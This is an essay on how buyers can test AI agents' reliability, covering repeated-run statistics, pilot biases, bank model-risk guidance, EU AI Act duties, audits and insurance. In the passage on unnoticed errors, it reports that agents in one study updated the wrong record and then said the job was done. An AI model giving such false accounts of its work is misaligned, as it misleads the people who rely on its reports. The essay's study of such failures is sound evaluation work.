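If the runs are independent, an agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time will do it correctly eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If an agent averages 90% across a batch of different tasks, the share it gets right eight times in a row could be anywhere from 43%, if every task is equally likely to fail, to 90%, if the same tasks fail every time. A buyer who runs each task only once can't tell where in that range the agent falls.

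*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Microsoft, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and car insurance claims. The agents attempted each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent left every record in the correct state and changed nothing else.

| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
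|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated on particular tasks, which a company could learn to give to people. If it had instead had the same 66.5% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have completed almost none of the tasks on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 is nine percentage points behind on single runs but 30 behind on succeeding in all 20, so a company that tried each task once would underestimate the difference. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so a vendor who could choose which run to show would have a successful one for nearly any of them.

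Results also depend on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded on 69% of the retail runs and 8% of the car insurance runs. An insurer that had only watched it process refunds would have greatly overestimated how well it handles claims. The customers and records were invented, and newer models will probably do better, so the percentages won't carry over to a real claims department.

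Even on easy questions, a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, but reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text. An insurer whose customers send photographs of dented cars should therefore test photographs separately.

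Wording can cause failures too. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models kept working well when a tool broke or data arrived in a new format, but many did worse when someone rephrased a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. A buyer can test for this by having several employees write the same request in their own words.

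### Repeating old cases or adding new ones

A buyer with enough money for 1,000 runs has to choose between repeating a few cases many times and running many cases once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to compare the two. If there are *M* cases with *N* runs each, the variance of the measured success rate is

(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

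Here *τ*² is how much the chance of success varies between cases, and *w* is the average variance of a single run on the same case. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the average success rate is 80%, the variance in success rate between cases (*τ*²) is 0.09, and the average variance between runs of the same case (*w*) is 0.07. A trial of 1,000 runs then estimates the average with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points if it runs 50 cases 20 times each, and about 2.5 points if it runs 1,000 cases once each. New cases are therefore much more useful than repeats for estimating the average, though repeats are better for finding out which cases the system handles unreliably. A buyer who wants to do both could run several hundred cases once and repeat 50 of them.

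Real agents' chances of success do seem to vary a lot from case to case. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running one claim 20 times is therefore much weaker evidence than running 20 different claims.

Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the insurer's trial includes no storm claims, 10,000 attempts won't show how the tool handles them.

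A trial can also help a buyer decide which answers to release without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot and the organization sets a maximum error rate, say 2%, for answers that go out unchecked. The method compares several cutoffs at once and picks the one that automates the most work within that limit, with a stated probability that the chosen cutoff will exceed it. It can automate more work when the system's wrong answers look different from its right ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but is not noticeably better at separating successes from failures on open-ended tasks.

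### What pilots leave out

Managers often start a pilot with the easiest cases to limit the damage if something goes wrong. This protects customers, but it tends to underestimate the failure rate. Suppose 90% of an insurer's claims are simple, with a 1% failure rate, and the rest are complicated, with a 20% failure rate. A pilot on simple claims will show a 1% failure rate, but the tool will fail on 2.9% of claims after rollout. The insurer can avoid this error, without exposing any customers, by testing the tool on a random sample of last year's claims.

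Staff also behave differently in a pilot because they know someone is watching and usually have time to check the output. If a tool is wrong on 10% of claims and the handlers catch 80% of its mistakes, 2% of claims end up wrong. If they catch only 40% a year later, when they have more files and the tool is no longer new, 6% end up wrong, though the tool hasn't changed. The experiments on automation bias make some decline in checking likely. The insurer can measure it by occasionally slipping claims with known errors into the ordinary work.

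A vendor's engineers may spend the pilot adjusting settings and fixing whatever goes wrong. The improvements may be real, but the insurer can no longer use the claims that exposed the problems to measure how well the tool handles new claims. It should hold some claims back and test the tool on them after the vendor has finished. It should also ask whether the same engineers will be available after the contract starts, since the pilot results partly reflect their help.

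Later updates are harder to test, because repeating a test of 3,000 claims for each new model would take another 500 hours. A company that keeps a few hundred past claims with agreed answers can quickly catch a large drop in quality, but it would miss a rise from one failure in 1,000 to two. Many companies would miss larger changes as well. HFS Research's *Turn AI trust from a leap of faith into a business discipline*, based on a survey conducted with the technology services company TCS, reports that 57% of 101 North American executives tracked error or failure rates, 59% trusted AI in critical work without constant human checks, and only 23% could routinely stop it from taking a wrong action.

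The most serious gap in a trial is the errors that nobody looks for, because they make a bad result look clean. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Under the rule of three, 100 apparently correct results normally put the upper limit on a tool's failure rate at 3%, but that limit rises to 6% if reviewers notice only half of its mistakes. Li, Ko and colleagues tested agents that sometimes updated the wrong record and reported that they had finished the job. A reviewer who read only the final message would have marked those runs as successes.

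Errors in the answer key can also make a tool look less reliable than it is. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks, and the models scored significantly better on the tasks without errors. An insurer's past decisions contain mistakes too, so a second handler should recheck any claim on which the tool and the file disagree before the insurer counts it as the tool's failure.

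### Whether a longer trial is worth the delay

Suppose the insurer expects to gain $20,000 a week from the fraud tool. Checking 3,000 claims takes 500 hours, or $30,000 at $60 an hour, and postpones the rollout by four weeks, which costs another $80,000. If one tool in five is bad enough to lose the insurer $1 million, and the trial would expose it, the trial prevents an average loss of $200,000 at a cost of $110,000. If only one in 20 is that bad, the trial prevents an average loss of $50,000, so the insurer should settle for a shorter one.

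Most of the cost in this example comes from waiting. The insurer could avoid much of it by using the tool during the trial while handlers still review every claim. This works less well for an agent that sends payments, because a reviewer may not find a mistake until after the money has gone.

Whether a trial is worth the money depends on the insurer's estimate of how many tools are bad, which comes from the same vendors, analysts and colleagues as its other beliefs. An executive who is already confident in the product will calculate that a trial isn't worth it. Outside checks can help because they don't depend on the buyer having doubts.

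### Rules for banks

American banks had official guidance on checking models long before chatbots. On April 17, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, including for models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Validators compare the model's outputs with what later happened. They need enough expertise and independence to object, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

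These rules are good for correcting an executive's belief because they require someone other than the project's sponsor to produce a figure. But the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not a customer service chatbot, although the agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for the chatbot. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about both generative and agentic AI.

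The guidance is also voluntary. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks rarely publish their validation results, so outsiders can't tell how often a validator has stopped a purchase or lowered an executive's expectations. The guidance sensibly lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells the people involved about the model's limitations and either restricts its use or monitors it more closely.

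### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance count as high-risk, but a tool that looks for fraudulent claims probably doesn't.

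The Act's most useful provision for a buyer requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with how the provider measured it. The vendors who left performance figures off the GovAI Coalition's form would have to supply some for such a system. However, the Act doesn't generally require a private deployer to check the stated accuracy on its own cases before using the system.

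Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so deployers need to confirm which date applies to their system. It is too early for good evidence that the duties change what companies buy. A postponement would save vendors and deployers some work, but buyers would wait longer for the accuracy figures.

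### Independent assurance

A buyer that can't run its own trial can pay an outside firm to test the product or ask the vendor for an independent report. If many buyers share one test, they don't each have to spend time and money on a separate one. But the vendor may have paid for the test, which can make the results less trustworthy.

New York City has required such checks by law since July 2023. Employers there that rely on automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so this count doesn't show how many broke it. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so a tool that picks poor candidates from every group could still pass on that measure.

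Outside audits have changed some buyers' decisions but not others. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores after an audit, while New York's police rejected the auditors' measure of ShotSpotter and tried to renew the contract. In both cases the auditors reported after the purchase, when admitting a mistake was more embarrassing than it would have been during bidding.

### What insurers charge or refuse to cover

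Insurers lose money if they underestimate how often a system fails, so a buyer could learn something from their prices that they can't learn from a vendor's brochure. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays out when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. Suppose an insurer charges a bank $60,000 a year to cover chatbot errors that cost $10,000 each. The premium also has to pay for expenses and profit, so the insurer presumably expects fewer than six such errors a year. If the vendor told the bank to expect one error in ten years, the bank should ask why the cover costs so much.

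The insurer may not know how reliable the product is either. With few past claims to learn from, it will charge extra to cover its own uncertainty, and it may rely on tests the vendor supplied. If the insurer did its own testing, a low premium is therefore stronger evidence for a product than a high premium is against it.

Exclusions are harder to interpret. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. An insurer may use it because it thinks the systems are unreliable. It may also fear that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers in the same week, which would be ruinous even if the model rarely failed. A company that finds the exclusion in its own policy therefore can't tell from it how likely a mistake is, though it does learn who will pay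 for one.

It is hard to find public evidence that insurance premiums or exclusions have changed a decision to buy AI. Still, a company can easily ask for an insurance quote while the trial is running. The insurer's questions may be as useful as the price, since an underwriter may ask how many cases were tested and what counted as a failure, which the executive should know before signing.
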